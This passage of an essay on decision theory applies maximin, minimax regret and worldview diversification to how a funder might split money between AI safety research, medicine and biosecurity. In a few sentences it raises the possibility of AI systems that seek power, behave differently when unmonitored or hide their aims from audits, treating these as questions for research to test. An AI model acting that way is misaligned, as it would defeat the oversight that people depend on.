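Some people think nobody can responsibly choose a value for p. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to researchers who fill gaps in their data with subjective probabilities that have little credible basis. They divide decisions under uncertainty into two steps. The first is to drop any option that another option matches or beats in every possible case. A medical project worth 9 in the dangerous world and 11 in the ordinary one would be dropped, because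 the existing medical programme beats it in both. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and no single rule is best for making that choice.

Precaution means guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Its strictest formal version, maximin, is to pick the option with the best worst case. Applied to the table, maximin gives safety only 2% of the money, because at that split the budget does 11.8 units of good in either world. Most advocates of precaution have a larger share for safety in mind.

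The result changes if the funder counts the harm from the catastrophe as well as the good that the budget does. If the dangerous world starts 1,000 units worse off, it is always the worst case, and maximin gives everything to safety. The rule can therefore justify almost opposite budgets, depending on whether the funder counts that harm. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026) describes another flaw, using a company that is choosing investments. If a project might be completely unproductive, a manager who looks only at the worst case will never invest in it. Likewise, a funder who followed this rule would never pay for research that might fail.

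Regret is a less erratic measure. It is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same world. The minimax regret rule, which builds on work by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be. With constant returns, the regrets are

If risk is high: 100 − (100s + 10(1 − s)) = 90(1 − s)

If AI is ordinary: 12 − (s + 12(1 − s)) = 11s

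The funder's shortfall from the best choice is the same in both worlds when safety's share, s, is 90/101, or about 89%. That shortfall is 9.8 units, whereas putting everything into medicine would risk a shortfall of 90. Starting the dangerous world 1,000 units lower would not change the split, because every option there loses the same amount. With logarithmic returns, equalizing the shortfalls gives safety about 72%.

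Economists use both maximin and minimax regret for climate policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) calls maximin "often too conservative" and minimax regret less so. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

Minimax regret ignores probability, which is a serious weakness of its own. Safety gets 89% of the budget whether the chance of high risk is one in two or one in a billion. If somebody persuades the funder to consider a world in which safety research is worth 1,000 units, safety's share rises to 99%. A funder who chose the rule to keep tiny probabilities from driving the budget would have given them even more influence. The rule makes sense only after people have agreed which possibilities are serious enough to include, and that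 agreement is itself a judgement about probability.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) offers a sensible compromise. It builds 100 models of the climate and economy from published work, then uses expected value for uncertain numbers within each model and minimax regret to choose between policies across the models. A research funder could likewise use probabilities where there is a track record, as with drug trials, and compare regrets only where experts disagree about how the world works.

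### Splitting the money by worldview

Disputes about probabilities sometimes hide disagreements about what matters, such as how much future generations count. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposed that it practise worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs, about facts, morals or methods, that favours a certain kind of giving.

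The simplest argument for splitting the budget across worldviews is diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good if spent on the best one and one unit if spent on any of the others. Splitting the money evenly does 14 units of good. If ten times the money does only twice as much good, spending it all on the best worldview does 10. Concentrating the money does more good once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, as some people who focus on future generations believe.

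His other argument is about fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before they knew who would end up rich, they might decide that whoever got most of the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. The rich person would achieve perhaps half as much by their own standards, but the others would gain far more than they otherwise could.

A funder could try to avoid this by assigning a probability to each moral view and averaging, but the result depends on the unit of value. Open Philanthropy illustrated this in early 2018 with an example about chickens. If there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% of a person and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing, its average value is 0.5% of a person. Measured in chickens, however, a person is worth either 100 or infinitely many, so the average is infinite and people always take priority. Future generations raise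 the same problem. Beckstead and Thomas add that under the usual way of averaging, anyone who gives a reckless theory any credence has to act recklessly.

According to *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving currently divides its money among four worldviews, based on how credible it finds each one. These focus on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. It admits that this approach won't do the most good by any single standard. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2018 it expected to give at least 50% to work judged by its long-term effects and about 10% to well-tested charities, and left much of the rest undecided.

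Dividing a budget between people can produce a different allocation from averaging their beliefs. Suppose the $100 million budget has two trustees, one who puts p at 1% and one who puts it at 20%. The average is 10.5%, just below the 11% threshold, so with constant returns, trustees who act on the average give everything to medicine. If each trustee controls half of the money, safety gets $50 million. Averaging is better if the trustees see themselves as answering the same factual question, and separate budgets are better if they disagree about values or if neither trusts the other's estimate.

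Separate budgets shouldn't be completely rigid. Open Philanthropy thought funders should accept a modest loss of ordinary good under one worldview when an exceptional opportunity arises under another. Rethink Priorities, a research group, also explores why bargaining can lead to shares that differ from the weights people give each worldview. Its *Moral Parliament Tool* simulates such decisions.

### Research that both sides value

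The two trustees may do better by funding something that neither would have chosen alone. Suppose a biosecurity programme to detect new diseases early and develop vaccines faster would do 60 units of good in the dangerous world and 8 in the ordinary one. It would do less good than safety research in the dangerous world, since it wouldn't stop a misaligned superintelligence, but it would still be useful in the ordinary world, because natural pandemics will still happen.

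| Use of the $100 million | Value to the trustee at 1% | Value to the trustee at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Half to safety, half to medicine | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| All to biosecurity | 8.5 | 18.4 |

One trustee would rather fund only medicine and the other only safety, but both prefer biosecurity to the even split. With constant returns, a single funder would choose biosecurity whenever p is between about 7% and 15%, the range where the choice between safety and medicine is hardest. With logarithmic returns and a p of 10%, biosecurity would get 37% of the budget, medicine 33% and safety 30%.

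Tests of AI systems can have the same advantage. A hospital needs to know how often a diagnostic system makes mistakes even if no AI ever seeks power, and some of the same methods could reveal a system that behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. But a test for ordinary errors may be useless for detecting a system that hides its aims, and some research on dangerous viruses creates the threat it is supposed to prevent. Each trustee should score individual projects because "biosecurity" and "testing" each include work that both trustees, only one or neither would value.

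### Which study to pay for first

Some of the budget can fund research into which world we are in. If p is 10% and returns are constant, the whole $100 million goes to medicine and is worth 11.8 units. A study could test whether trained systems keep the same goals as they become more capable, and would identify the right world 80% of the time.

There is a 26% chance that the study points to high risk. That would raise p to 31%, and the money would move to safety, where it would be worth 31.5 units. Otherwise p would fall to about 3%, and the money would stay in medicine, worth 11.9. The average is

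0.26 × 31.5 + 0.74 × 11.9 ≈ 17.0

The study therefore adds about 5.2 units. Even if it cost $30 million, the remaining $70 million would do slightly more good than $100 million spent without the study.

The same study is worth nothing to someone who starts at 1%, because an alarming result would raise p only to about 4% and the money would stay in medicine. It is also worth nothing to someone who starts at 50%, because a reassuring result would lower p only to 20%. A study could change the first person's decision only if it had a possible result at least 12 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the ordinary one, and the second person's only if it had one at least 8 times as likely in the ordinary world as in the dangerous one. Before paying for a study, a funder can ask both camps which results would change their budgets, and drop the study if neither can name one.

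When returns diminish, nearly every result moves some money, so a funder can rank studies by how much they would move. With logarithmic returns and a p of 10%, safety starts with $48 million of the $100 million. Here are three invented studies:

| Study | Possible results | Safety budget afterwards | Average amount moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do systems keep their goals? | p rises to 31% (26% chance) or falls to 3% (74%) | $73 million or $24 million | $25 million |
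| Did past safety grants work? | Safety research is twice as effective as assumed (4 in 9) or a fifth as effective (5 in 9) | $65 million or $16 million | $25 million |
| Another expert survey | p rises to 12% or falls to 8% (equally likely) | $52 million or $43 million | $5 million |

The review of past grants would shift as much money as the study of AI systems and would probably cost much less. The survey would shift a fifth as much money but be worth less than a fifth as much, because the gain from correcting a budget grows roughly with the square of the correction. Studying effectiveness may be more useful than seeking the better forecasts that funders uncertain about AI tend to ask for, since estimates of effectiveness are even rougher.

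*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses minimax regret to choose a fixed share of computing power for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases it tests, committing early loses little unless safety work also makes AI more capable. Finding out whether it does is therefore more urgent than measuring exactly how productive the research is. Open Philanthropy was also willing to spend significant sums on research into the worldviews themselves, because its largest decisions depended on them.

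### When to change the split

Small changes in p matter most when p is low. With logarithmic returns, a rise from 1% to 2% increases safety's share from 14% to 20%, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only a third of a percentage point. A sceptical funder therefore has more reason than a worried one to watch for new evidence, but may be less inclined to do so.

The best split can also change when other funders change their giving, even if everyone's beliefs stay the same. In the earlier example, the funder gave safety $48 million because others were already giving it $80 million. If the others raise their giving to $130 million, the funder's contribution should drop to about $30 million. Philanthropic funding for AI safety has more than tripled in a year, so a split based on last year's figures could be badly out of date.

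If the trustees decide in advance what evidence would change p, they will be less tempted to treat every new result as support for what they already believed. They might agree to raise p if a capable system hid its aims from a thorough audit, and to lower it if several generations of systems passed audits that reliably caught planted faults.

Frequent changes to the split disrupt research, because groups can't hire people for a three-year project on money that may disappear after one. A funder can honour existing grants and apply the new split only to new money, with a reserve for urgent opportunities. It also helps to build expertise early, since a funder that has spent nothing on safety for ten years will find it hard to spend $50 million well in the year it changes its mind. Open Philanthropy planned to revise its shares repeatedly as its giving grew, and Karnofsky wanted staff who knew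 several fields so that the foundation could expand quickly in whichever one came to look best.
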